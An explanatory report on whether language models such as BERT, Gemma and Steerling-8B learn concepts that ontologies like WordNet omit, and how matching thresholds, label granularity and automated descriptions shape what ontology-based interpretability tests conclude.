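# Whether Language Models Learn Concepts Outside Human Taxonomies, and What This Means for Evaluation

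## What a concept, an ontology and an ontology-based test are

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict words, either the next word of a passage or a word that someone has blanked out. It learns to treat some words alike and others differently without being given a list of categories. To find out what it has learned, researchers often compare its groupings with categories that people have already written down. Computer scientists call a structured list of categories and the relations between them an ontology. WordNet, a widely used ontology for English, is a hand-built database that groups words by meaning and links specific meanings to general ones. When a model's groupings differ from the ontology's, it is hard to know what to conclude.

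Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) found in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, separated animals into land, sea and flying groups. Suppose the sea group contains "dolphin", "shark" and "octopus", and a tester checks it against WordNet. The tester counts a group as correct if WordNet has a category narrower than "animal" that covers every member. WordNet mostly follows zoology here, with dolphins under "toothed whale", sharks under fish and octopuses under molluscs, so the narrowest category that covers all three is "animal". The group therefore fails, and the model loses a mark for a distinction that most people would accept.

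WordNet has an entry for "sea animal". Princeton University's *noun.animal* (2011), the file that holds WordNet's animal entries, defines it to include fishes, molluscs and many mammals. But HyperDic's *marine_creature* page, from an online dictionary that displays WordNet's links, shows only one narrower term under the entry, "by-catch", which means unwanted creatures caught in nets meant for another species. A program that follows the links would therefore not find dolphins under "sea animal", although a person reading the definition would put them there.

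The tester could relax the rule and accept "animal" as a match. The sea group would then pass, but the land and flying groups would pass with the same label, so the score would no longer reflect the model's distinction among these groups.

### Representations, clusters and features

When a language model processes a sentence, it computes a list of numbers for each word, called the word's representation. BERT, the model in the animal case, computes a new list at each of its twelve layers (the successive stages of calculation). The list depends on the surrounding sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about a river than in a financial report. Treating the numbers as coordinates makes each occurrence of a word a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Words that the model handles in similar ways tend to lie close together.

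In the rest of this report, a "learned concept" is a distinction that a model's representations encode and that a researcher can locate in them. The model doesn't need to have a word for the distinction or be conscious of anything.

One way to find a learned concept is to look for clusters of nearby points. Dalvi and colleagues grouped about 210,000 word occurrences from news text, using an algorithm that repeatedly merged the two groups whose union would be least spread out, until 1,000 groups remained. They chose 1,000 because it avoided both very large clusters and a great many tiny ones. Human annotators then decided whether each cluster in a sample was meaningful. Its words could be related by meaning (names of ice-hockey teams), by grammar (first-person singular verbs) or only by spelling (words that begin with "anti"). If the annotators found no relation, the cluster counted as uninterpretable.

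That last rule makes human recognition part of the definition of a concept. Researchers who use it can discover groupings missing from the reference lists, but they cannot count a grouping as a concept if their annotators don't understand it. The broader definition given above, a distinction that someone can locate, allows for such concepts.

A feature is either a single unit of the network or a direction in the space of representations. A direction is given by a fixed set of weights, one for each number in a word's representation. Such a feature is active on a word when the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its weight, is high. Many features can be active on the same occurrence of a word, whereas the clustering described above puts each occurrence in exactly one group. For example, the word "dolphins" might activate one feature for the sea, another for mammals and a third for plural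 nouns.

Researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rewrite a model's representations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. It is "sparse" because only a few features are in use at any one time, and an "autoencoder" because its output must reproduce its input. The dictionary can contain thousands or millions of features, which initially have no labels. A person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label.

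The label given to a feature can mislead. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a unit, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative in tone. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such a name encourages people to assume the unit represents a human concept when it only overlaps with one. They would write the word with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways no one has yet worked out. If they are right, a match between a feature and a human category is weaker evidence than it looks, which is a reason to doubt high scores on ontology-based tests as much as low ones.

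### WordNet and tests built on it

A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University, led by George Miller, began WordNet in 1985. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes the first aim as helping people search dictionaries by concept instead of alphabetically. The group also wanted to test psychologists' theories about how people store words in memory. Psychologists had usually tested these theories on fifty or a hundred examples, and a database of the whole common vocabulary would allow a more rigorous test.

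The basic unit of WordNet is the synset, a set of words that can stand for the same meaning. "Board" is in one synset with "plank" and in another with "committee". Miller and colleagues write that synsets "merely signify that the concepts exist", rather than explaining them. They assume that readers know English and will recognise the meaning from the words.

The links that matter most for testing connect a specific concept to a more general one. WordNet's editors place one noun synset under another if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". A maple is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant, so a maple is also a kind of plant. An ontology built on this relation is a taxonomy. WordNet also links parts to wholes and opposites to each other, but its nouns form a taxonomy with the synset "entity" at the top.

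WordNet 3.1, the last version from Princeton, has 117,791 synsets, according to *English WordNet 2019* (McCrae, Rademaker and colleagues, 2019). *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (Georgiev and Georgiev, 2025) counts 82,192 meanings among WordNet's nouns and 84,505 links from specific meanings to more general ones. A strict tree of that size would have 82,191 links, so some meanings must have more than one parent. Many words also have more than one meaning. "Horse" has five: the animal, the gymnastic apparatus, the chess piece, the sawhorse and the cavalry.

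Biology has similar reference works, such as the Gene Ontology, which lists the functions that genes and their products can have and links specific functions to more general ones.

An ontology-based test compares something taken from a model with the corresponding entries in the ontology, using a rule to decide whether the two agree. Some tests score what the model writes, such as its answer to whether a maple is a kind of plant. Others score its internal structure, as in the animal case. In both kinds of test, the tester must decide some things that the ontology does not settle, such as which of the five entries for "horse" a word refers to, how much of a group must fall under a category, and how general that category may be.

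### Human ontologies are also choices

*WordNet* (Miller, 1995) explains that the team picked relations that apply broadly in English and that a user without training in linguistics would find familiar. *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2001) notes that WordNet's hierarchy resembles the hierarchies of types common in artificial intelligence, but that its makers did not design it for that use. A model that departs from WordNet is therefore not necessarily wrong about how the world divides up.

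People group animals differently for different purposes. Semantic Domains is a list of topics that helps linguists collect the words of a language for a dictionary. Its section on mammals, *1.6.1.1 Mammal*, puts whales, seals and sea cows under the heading "Sea mammal", though they belong to three separate zoological orders, and describes bats as flying mammals. Sorting animals by where they live is therefore an ordinary human practice, so whether a model's grouping by habitat counts as agreement with human categories can depend on whose categories the tester uses.

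Ontologies also leave things out and need correction. WordNet's entry for "jackal" gives the Latin name *Canis aureus*, which refers to only one species. McCrae and colleagues call this an obvious gap, because "jackal" covers four closely related species. They say each species should have its own synset, under a general one for jackals. A model that grouped several jackal species together would have a correct category that WordNet did not properly represent. McCrae and colleagues also object to making "impressionist" a direct subtype of "painter", since that implies that impressionists worked only in paint.

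Some concepts are missing from Princeton WordNet because it is old. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond complain that it lacks recently coined words and draws some distinctions of meaning too finely and others too coarsely. Volunteers now maintain a successor, Open English Wordnet, whose *Downloads* page lists "tablet (computer)" among the new or improved entries of 2022, twelve years after the first iPad. The most recent edition is dated 31 December 2025. A model's score could therefore change from one edition to the next even if the model stays the same.

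Language also affects which concepts get an entry. English has words for vehicles with wheels but no everyday word for vehicles on runners, such as sleds. German has one, *Kufenfahrzeug*. WordNet's editors generally include only concepts that English already has words for, but they added an entry for "wheeled vehicle" because they needed a way to divide up vehicles. Builders of wordnets still disagree about whether to add such entries. A project to link wordnets across European languages had to create new records for concepts that English had no word for.

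### The argument in outline

The case against reading a low score as a failure runs as follows.

1. Models learn from data, not from the ontology. BERT's training rewarded it for predicting missing words, and agreement with WordNet earned it nothing.
2. The data support many groupings. Words turn up in similar sentences because the things they name live in the same place, cost similar amounts, or appear in the same kind of news story.
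3. An ontology records some of these groupings, which people selected for a purpose and mostly within one language.
4. A model can therefore learn a sound distinction that the ontology omits.
5. An ontology-based test gives credit only for agreement, so it awards the same mark to a sound but missing distinction as to a meaningless one.
6. A low score, then, need not mean a missing ability.

The conclusion is hard to dispute because it claims little. A low score has more than one possible explanation, and the argument doesn't establish which one holds in any given case. How often models learn sound distinctions that ontologies omit is an empirical question. Someone could accept all six steps and still expect this to be rare, because the people who wrote the text that models learn from used the same categories that WordNet's editors set out to record.

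Step 4 also depends heavily on the word "sound", because a pattern can be in the training data and missing from the ontology and still be a poor guide to the world. Dalvi and colleagues found a cluster in which BERT had grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". The grouping reflects a real pattern in the training text, but it carried over to a sentence that praised welfare staff for "good housekeeping", where nothing indicated anyone's sex. The researchers treat it as a bias.

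The test is still valid for some purposes. If the tester wants to know whether a model distinguishes mammals from fish, and it does not, then the low score is correct, even if the model groups animals well by habitat. The score becomes misleading when someone treats agreement with WordNet as a measure of how much the model understands about animals in general.

### Three senses of "novel concept"

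Researchers say that models learn "novel" concepts, and the word covers at least three claims of very different strength.

An *unlisted concept* is one that the ontology in use does not contain, though ordinary language can express it. BERT, for example, separates decimal numbers in percentages (9.6 percent) from those in sums of money (9.6 billion euros). The standard English part-of-speech tags put both in one class, cardinal numbers. An editor could describe the difference in a sentence and add it to the list. A concept that is unlisted in one ontology can have an entry in another.

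An *unnamed concept* has no established word in human language, but people could still learn it or have it explained to them. The clearest example comes from AlphaZero, a program (not a language model) that learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human. Hewitt and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. Despite their title, Hewitt and colleagues are mostly concerned with concepts of this kind. They grant that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, but they want new words because such descriptions are too long and cumbersome to use.

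An *inexpressible concept* is one that humans could never adequately express, however long they tried. Philosophers also use the term "alien content". This term can mislead, because Hewitt and colleagues also call the chess concepts "alien", and grandmasters learned those. No one can state an example of an inexpressible concept, so any evidence has to be indirect. Dalvi and colleagues think it plausible that BERT learns word relations that humans cannot comprehend. Their uninterpretable clusters cannot establish this, because annotators would also fail to interpret a cluster that was an accident of the clustering method, or one based on a relation that nobody had yet explained to them.

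## How learned concepts are matched to human categories, and how many match

Only 39 of the 1,000 clusters (3.9%) that Dalvi and colleagues took from BERT's last layer matched a WordNet label. The way the researchers did the matching explains much of this gap, so the low figure is weaker evidence than it seems that BERT sorts words in its own way.

### Counting matches in BERT

The researchers started from 250,000 sentences of news, about five million words. Clustering that many points would take too much memory (200,000 points already need about 400 gigabytes), so they dropped grammatical words such as "the", words that appeared only once, and words that appeared more than ten times. That left the roughly 210,000 occurrences mentioned earlier. They clustered each layer separately.

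Next they labelled the same words with existing human categories. For grammatical categories, such as parts of speech, they trained taggers on hand-labelled text and ran them on the news sentences. They also looked each word up in WordNet and in LIWC, a collection of word lists that psychologists use to study things like personality and health through people's choice of words. Finally, they recorded surface properties, such as whether a word begins with a capital letter. A cluster matched a label if at least 90% of its words had that label. The results for the last layer were as follows.

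| Kind of label | Example | Matching clusters (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | cardinal number | 297 |
| Capitalisation | title case | 229 |
| Semantic tag | month of the year | 96 |
| Detailed grammatical role | word that turns a noun phrase into a prepositional phrase | 87 |
| Place in a phrase | first word of a noun phrase | 63 |
| WordNet | food | 39 |
| Place in the sentence | first word | 35 |
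| Shared string of letters | "ace" | 20 |
| LIWC | words about space | 15 |
| Suffix | "-est" | 5 |

The rows overlap. A cluster of surnames, for instance, can match both "proper noun" and "title case", so the numbers don't add up to the total share of clusters with a match.

Two choices in the set-up lowered the WordNet figure. The first was to use words that appear between two and ten times in a large sample of news. These are often names, and WordNet lists few of the footballers and small towns that newspapers mention. The second was to report only the last layer in the table. WordNet gives a word the same labels in every sentence, whereas the representations in BERT's later layers depend more on context. Dalvi and colleagues found that WordNet matches were more common in the early layers and fell steadily after the middle ones. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*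 (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), a larger study by several of the same researchers, used more frequent words and averaged over all layers. Across the seven models tested, between 11% and 21% of clusters matched a WordNet label.

### Which WordNet labels the studies used

Neither study compared clusters with WordNet's fine categories. The appendix to the BERT study names WordNet but does not list the labels, though the examples elsewhere in the paper ("food", "plants" and "person") are broad. The appendix by Sajjad and colleagues lists 26 labels for nouns, two for adjectives and one for adverbs. These labels correspond to the files into which WordNet's editors sort entries, where all the animals, for example, are in one file.

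BERT's sea, land and flying animals would therefore all pass this test under the label "animal", as they did under the relaxed rule in the dolphin example. The 3.9% figure does not show whether BERT's categories follow WordNet's taxonomy, because the researchers did not compare the two.

A BERT cluster can match none of these labels, broad as they are, and still make sense to people. One cluster that Dalvi and colleagues show as unmatched consists of foods and plants. WordNet's editors keep foods and plants in separate files, although "carrot" has an entry in each. A cluster divided between the two files can miss the 90% threshold for both, even though a cook or a gardener would see nothing odd in it.

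### How the threshold and the labels decide the verdict

Suppose a cluster contains 20 words and 17 of them (85%) are past-tense verbs. The cluster does not count as a match. If one of the other three words were also a past-tense verb, the share would be 90% and the cluster would match, even though the model would have learned almost the same thing.

The choice of labels can matter more than the threshold. A cluster of 20 verbs might contain nine in the past tense, seven in the present and four ending in "-ing". Each form has a different standard part-of-speech tag, so the best label covers only 45% of the cluster. If the tester merges all the verb tags into one, the share rises to 100%.

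Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, and the share of clusters with a match rose from 30% to 50%. In the later study, Sajjad and colleagues list nine merged classes: adjectives, adverbs, conjunctions, determiners, nouns, numbers, prepositions, pronouns and verbs. The rise means that about 200 of the 1,000 clusters had failed to match only because they mixed, say, singular and plural nouns. This is a *granularity mismatch*, a disagreement that arises only because one set of categories is finer than the other.

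A human category can also be broader than a learned concept. BERT has separate clusters for percentages and sums of money, but the test counts both as matches with "cardinal number" and so does not record the distinction. A difference in granularity can therefore hide a learned concept as well as make an ordinary one look new.

Sajjad and colleagues give the matching rule in a general form. For a cluster *c*, a human category *z* and a threshold θ, it amounts to this:

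Λ<sub>θ</sub>(*z*, *c*) = 1 if |*c* ∩ *z*| / |*c*| ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

Here |*c* ∩ *z*| is the number of words in both the cluster and the category, |*c*| is the number of words in the cluster, and θ is 0.9. The printed formula divides by the size of the human category instead. That must be a slip, because a cluster would then need to contain 90% of all nouns to match "noun", and the paper's own examples use the size of the cluster. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022), a related paper, divides by the size of the concept being matched.

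The rule tests whether a cluster lies inside a category, not whether it covers the category. A cluster of twenty past-tense verbs counts as a match even if the model has scattered the rest over fifty other clusters. A match is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that the model "has" the human concept.

The rule also favours small clusters. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster containing only "good" and "great", which matches "adjective" at 100%. If half of all words were nouns, a random pair would fully match "noun" one time in four, while a random group of 20 would reach 90% only about one time in 5,000. Splitting the data into more clusters can therefore raise the score, though the researchers report similar patterns with 600 clusters and with 1,000.

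Durrani and colleagues have good evidence that the method can find matches, at least for parts of speech. They used a stricter threshold of 95% and ignored clusters with five or fewer different words. At most 23% of clusters in ordinary BERT matched a part of speech. After they trained BERT further to label parts of speech, about 84% did. When they instead trained it to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, fewer than 5% of clusters in the final layers matched. How well a model matches a set of categories thus depends heavily on whether its training rewarded those categories.

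### Match rates in seven models

Sajjad and colleagues also measured the share of clusters that matched at least one label of any kind. It ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, and was 47.2% for BERT. With coarser tags for grammar and meaning, BERT's share rose to 61.5% and XLM-R's to 81.0%.

These figures are not a reliable ranking of how well the models understand language. Much of XLM-R's high score comes from spelling. Its vocabulary has to serve many languages, so it splits words into small pieces, and many of its clusters, especially in the lower layers, group words only because they share a string of letters. The study counts such strings as human-defined categories, though few people would call "words with 'ace' in them" a concept. XLNet had the lowest match rate but does better than BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding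 tests.

Many of the remaining clusters were mixtures. In BERT, averaged over layers, 13% of clusters fitted a single part-of-speech tag, another 11% fitted a combination of two, and another 14% a combination of three. Combining tags helps to describe a cluster, but a match proves little by itself, since any cluster will fit if the tester allows enough tags. Other clusters are more informative, such as one that contains verbs in several tenses with closely related meanings. No label on the researchers' lists captured what these verbs had in common. Sajjad and colleagues call such concepts novel, but in the terms used here they are unlisted, because a reader can see the relation at once.

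### What people made of the clusters

Dalvi and colleagues also showed three annotators a random sample of 279 of the last layer's 1,000 clusters, along with the sentences in which the words appeared. The annotators judged 243 clusters (87.1%) meaningful and the other 36 not. Their agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers conventionally call this level "substantial".

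Annotators could make sense of nearly nine in ten clusters from the same layer in which 3.9% matched WordNet. Their labels help explain the difference. The annotators needed 174 labels, including ice hockey, wine, places in Germany, weather disasters and characters from *Game of Thrones*. A standard list has "person" where BERT separates baseball players, footballers and actors. Other labels, such as "compound words" and "food and plant", cut across the usual lists. BERT had also often arranged its fine categories in a sensible hierarchy. The annotators looked at 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters and found that 142 would make a meaningful larger group, such as British and American rock bands.

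The bar for "meaningful" was low, since a shared suffix or hyphen was enough. The annotators may also have had a good deal of help. In *ConceptX*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) say the annotation platform offered a Google search for unfamiliar words and automatic labels for clusters that matched an existing category. Seeing a suggested label may make it easier for an annotator to find a pattern.

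A "meaningful" cluster is also not necessarily sound. People easily recognise the cluster that joins mothers with housekeepers and nannies, because they know the stereotype. An evaluation that credited every cluster people could name would credit this one too.

People could recognise the novel concepts in this study and put them into words. Most were finer than the categories on the lists or combined several of them. If BERT also learned concepts that people could not recognise, they would have to be among the 36 rejected clusters, mixed in with noise. Researchers face a similar problem with features of protein models that no biological database labels.

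There is some reason to expect a lot of noise, because the clustering algorithm had to assign every word to a cluster, even words that were not close to any others. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm that clusters only densely packed points and leaves out the rest. They applied it to GPT-2 and to newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Typically only about 45% of word pieces fell into any cluster, with more in the early layers and fewer in the later ones. The models and settings differ from those in the BERT study, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. But if half the words in BERT's last layer also had no natural cluster, forcing them all into clusters would probably produce some that nobody could interpret. Methods for extracting features can also give different results from one run to the next.

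### A fixed vocabulary for images

Image recognition researchers met the problem of missing labels earlier. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied which visual concepts single units of a network had learned. They combined several collections of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, and edited the labels so that each corresponded to an English word. For each unit, they marked the places in the images where its responses were in the top 0.5%, then compared these places with the regions that people had marked for each of the 1,197 labels.

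Their measure is the area that the unit and the label share, divided by the total area they cover together. Unlike the rule for BERT's clusters, it lowers a unit's score both for responding outside the category and for covering only part of it. But the threshold is much lower, at 0.04. If a unit responds to 100 patches of image, people have marked 100 patches as "dog", and eight patches are in both sets, the two sets together cover 192 patches. The score is 8/192, just over 0.04, so the unit could count as a dog detector. Bau and colleagues say that changing the threshold changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. The method is therefore suitable for comparing networks, but a statement such as "half the units match a concept" means little without the threshold.

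Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but that is missing from their list. In their check, human raters saw the image patches that most activated each unit and decided whether a phrase described them. For units that people could interpret in the last of the five layers tested, the raters accepted 71% of the labels from the list and 91% of descriptions that people had written freely. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Early units respond to simple colours and textures, and the list had too few words for these, which explains most of the apparent failures in that layer.

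A fixed list can also produce the wrong match. The program labeled one unit "crosswalk", the best-fitting word on its list, while the person who described the unit had written "horizontal lines". A reader who saw only the label might think the network had learned something about roads.

In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the units of one layer with mixtures of those units, in a way that the next layer could exactly undo. The altered network could still tell images apart as well as before, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Because the mixing lost no information, a low score for single units cannot show that a network lacks a concept.

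### Free-text descriptions

A tester can avoid a fixed list of concepts by having another language model write a free-form label for each feature, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this approach. Free-form labels can cover unlisted concepts as easily as listed ones, which solves the main problem with Network Dissection.

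A request to describe a feature will normally produce a description in human words, whether the feature tracks a familiar concept, an unnamed one or nothing coherent. The share of features that have a description is therefore close to 100% and can't be used to estimate how many match human categories. All the evidence has to come from tests of how well the descriptions fit the features.

In the most common test, another model predicts, from the description alone, how active the feature will be on each word of a new passage. The tester then compares the predictions with the real activity. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons (single units) of GPT-2 XL, an older model. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the descriptions, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of a possible 1.

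The other neurons do not necessarily track concepts beyond human language. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short phrase describes well. The describing model often writes summaries that are too broad. The predicting model also makes mistakes, and it can do well for reasons unrelated to the quality of the description. Feldhus and Kopf add that describing models may be better at simple categories, such as city names, than at abstract or relational ones, such as subject-verb agreement. If so, the descriptions would make a model's concepts look more ordinary than they are.

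### Steerling-8B

BERT is old and small by current standards, so its clusters may be a poor guide to what newer models learn. Specht and colleagues studied newer models but did not measure agreement with WordNet. They compared the models with one another and had a language model sort the clusters into broad types, such as grammatical and semantic. A better test would use a recent model that separates the concepts people have given it from those it has formed by itself.

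The company Guide Labs built one. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model in February, after training on 1.35 trillion word pieces. The company is the source for all the figures that follow. It explains the design in a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Before the model predicts a word, it splits its representation *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε.

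The part *k* is a weighted sum of taught concepts, *u* is a weighted sum of concepts that the model forms during training, and ε is what remains. Training pushes *u* to capture what the taught concepts miss. The unmatched concepts, which Dalvi and colleagues had to look for after training, are therefore in a separate part of this model that anyone can inspect.

To make the list of taught concepts, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short stretches of text. This produced 14 million different tags, which the company grouped into 80,000 clusters. It dropped about 17,000 clusters that a language model labeled incoherent, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. A smaller program then marked where these concepts appeared in the training text, and the training rewarded Steerling for predicting the marks.

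The technical report warns that a language model can give a fluent name to a group of texts that have nothing in common. To check for this, the researchers showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 taught concepts, and asked them to name the concept themselves and rate how recognisable it was. The participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27%, and saw an incoherent or noisy list in 17%. In a second round, people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, human-written names 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less.

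The 17% also helps interpret BERT's 36 rejected clusters, a rejection rate of 13%. These Steerling concepts began as tags in ordinary English, so people can express them, yet participants sometimes saw nothing in the word lists. Participants had less information than the BERT annotators, who could read whole sentences. But since familiar concepts can produce a similar rejection rate, BERT's 13% is not a sign of concepts beyond human understanding.

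Steerling also formed about 100,000 concepts that it was not taught. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of them as novel. Its main examples are British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, typing errors, and garbled characters from misread text files. All of these are easy to name. They are novel only in that the company's list of 33,732 concepts did not include them, which makes them unlisted concepts.

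The examples may not be typical. Guide Labs interprets a self-learned concept by looking at the words it makes the model most likely to produce, and names the concept if those words share a theme. This works well for British spelling, but it would work badly for a concept that affects many different words a little or matters only in certain contexts. The concepts that are hardest to name are therefore the least likely to appear among the examples.

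Guide Labs scored all the concepts on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations. Most taught concepts scored around 0.35 to 0.45 and most self-learned ones around 0.20 to 0.30, though the two groups' scores overlapped a good deal. A language model given each concept's top words and label rated both kinds about equally "crisp", at 7 or 8 out of 10. These ratings deserve less weight, because Guide Labs cautions in its technical report that a language model may rate a label as convincing when people would not recognise any concept behind it. The human naming study covered only taught concepts, so there is no comparable figure for how many of the 100,000 self-learned ones people would recognise.

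## How closely models' organisation of meaning follows human categories

The match rates in the last section, including BERT's 3.9% for WordNet, come from studies that started with a model's clusters and compared them with flat lists of labels. Other studies started with WordNet's hierarchy, in which dogs are mammals and mammals are animals, and looked for it in the model. They report much closer agreement with human categories.

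### WordNet's hierarchy in the geometry of models

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a model's calculation. By then the model has turned the text so far, *x*, into a list of numbers, λ(*x*). It also stores a fixed list, γ(*y*), for every word *y* that could come next. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The higher the sum, the more probable the word:

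*P*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)).

Suppose "animal" corresponds to a direction in this space. Moving λ(*x*) in that direction should make animal words more probable and change nothing else. In particular, it should not change the odds of a mammal word against a bird word, because then the direction would stand for a blend of "animal" and "mammal". Park and colleagues prove that this requirement fixes the geometry. The vector ℓ for a narrow concept must equal the vector for the broader concept plus something at right angles to it:

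ℓ<sub>animal</sub> · (ℓ<sub>mammal</sub> − ℓ<sub>animal</sub>) = 0.

"Mammal" and "bird" then share an "animal" part and differ in the rest.

The proof assumes that such vectors exist, so the researchers tested whether they do. They estimated vectors for 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets from WordNet, using Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA-3. In one test, they computed each vector from 70% of a synset's words and checked it on the other 30%. The theory predicts that these held-out words should score 1 on their concept's vector and unrelated words 0, and the actual scores were close to these values. When the researchers shuffled the model's vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored about 0. Concepts that are close together in WordNet had similar vectors too. The vectors for siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" were similar with the original word vectors but not with the shuffled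 ones.

Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" multiplied the odds of animal words against plant words by about 170. On average, it barely changed the odds of reptile words against mammal words, though the odds for individual word pairs often shifted by a factor of two or three.

The right angles are weaker evidence than they appear, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique from 2025, repeated the analysis with made-up categories and found the same pattern. One of these categories, listed in an earlier version called *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "submarine". The pattern also appeared when the critics replaced the model's stored vectors with random numbers.

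A small example shows why. Take three words whose vectors *a*, *b* and *c* have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Put them in an invented category and represent it by their average, *m* = (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3. Now make a subcategory that contains only the first word. Then *m* · (*a* − *m*) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, whatever the words mean. (The critique prints the sum of the three vectors, but the result needs the average.)

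Park and colleagues' own control supports the critics on this point, because the difference between the child's vector and the parent's stayed perpendicular to the parent's vector even after shuffling. But the example works only because the same word helps to define both the category and the subcategory. In a further control, Park and colleagues reduced this overlap by picking a separate random 70% of words for each synset. The right angles remained in the real model, but in the shuffled one the cosine (a measure of angle that is 0 for perpendicular directions) moved to about −0.2, roughly nine times the typical value for random directions in Gemma. The vector for "mammal" therefore contains the "animal" part even when the two vectors come from partly different words. This control and the held-out words are good evidence that the model's last step reflects WordNet's hierarchy.

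These results are not evidence that the model organises words only in that way. Park and colleagues mention a contrast between living in a house and living in water, which cuts across the one between birds and mammals. Their framework allows both, but every category they measured at this scale came from WordNet, so a model that also groups dolphins with sharks could still pass all these tests.

### Where the geometry comes from

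Park and colleagues derive the geometry from what a concept's vector ought to do. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive much the same geometry from how often words appear near each other. For two words *i* and *j*, they compare the probability of finding both in a short stretch of text, *P<sub>ij</sub>*, with the probability if the words were unrelated, *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*:

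*M<sub>ij</sub>* = (*P<sub>ij</sub>* − *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*) / ½(*P<sub>ij</sub>* + *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*).

The value is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than they would by chance. Nava and Wyart found that its average falls steeply as words get farther apart in WordNet, by about 70% for each extra link in the curve they fitted. For example, "tree" and "plant" appear together more often than "tree" and "organism".

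Their theory treats *M* as if it depended on this distance alone. It applies directly to word2vec, a 2013 program that gives each word a single vector. It in effect builds these vectors from the strongest patterns in the table of *M* values. In a regular tree with two branches at every fork, swapping the branches leaves all the distances unchanged. Because of this symmetry, each pattern either varies only with a word's level in the tree or is positive on one branch of a fork and negative on the other. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading patterns split large branches before small ones. In their example, one pattern separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

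Nava and Wyart tested this on thousands of 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. Vectors from word2vec and Gemma 2B both fitted the predicted patterns much better than shuffled vectors did. They also built vectors from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and these also nearly passed Park and colleagues' right-angle test. A model therefore needs no special mechanism for hierarchies. People write about related things together, so a system that learns from the statistics of their text will pick up much of WordNet's structure.

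This explanation makes agreement with WordNet less surprising, but it gives no reason to expect WordNet's categories to be the only ones. The theory describes how often words co-occur on average at each distance in WordNet and leaves out the variation around that average. "Dolphin" and "shark" are far apart in WordNet, yet writers often mention them together, so a grouping by habitat would come from the variation that the theory omits. Nava and Wyart expect words to be organised by several kinds of attribute at once, including gender, season and location. They excluded words with several meanings among their candidates and have not extended the theory to how modern language models are trained.

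### Reading and editing a model's hierarchy

A model's stored vectors could contain a hierarchy that doesn't affect how the model handles a particular sentence. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) examined the middle layers of four models from the Llama and Qwen3 families. They used hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, including multi-word names such as "Babe Ruth".

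For each level of each hierarchy, the researchers fitted a linear map (a fixed table of weights) from a child's representation in one layer to its parent's in a later layer. Running the map backwards gave them a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". They fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others. For places, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested on Asia and Africa.

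The directions picked out the right parent in 53% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the hierarchy. With shuffled parents, the figure fell below 2%. These results cover only relations the models had already identified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so they don't show how much of each hierarchy the models know.

Editing was less reliable. The researchers subtracted the direction for the true parent, added the direction for a different one, and checked whether the model now rated the new parent as more probable. This worked in 12% to 75% of cases. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right parent 80% of the time, but editing along them changed the model's prediction only 12% of the time. A researcher can therefore use a direction to recover a relation from a model even when that direction has little influence on the model's predictions.

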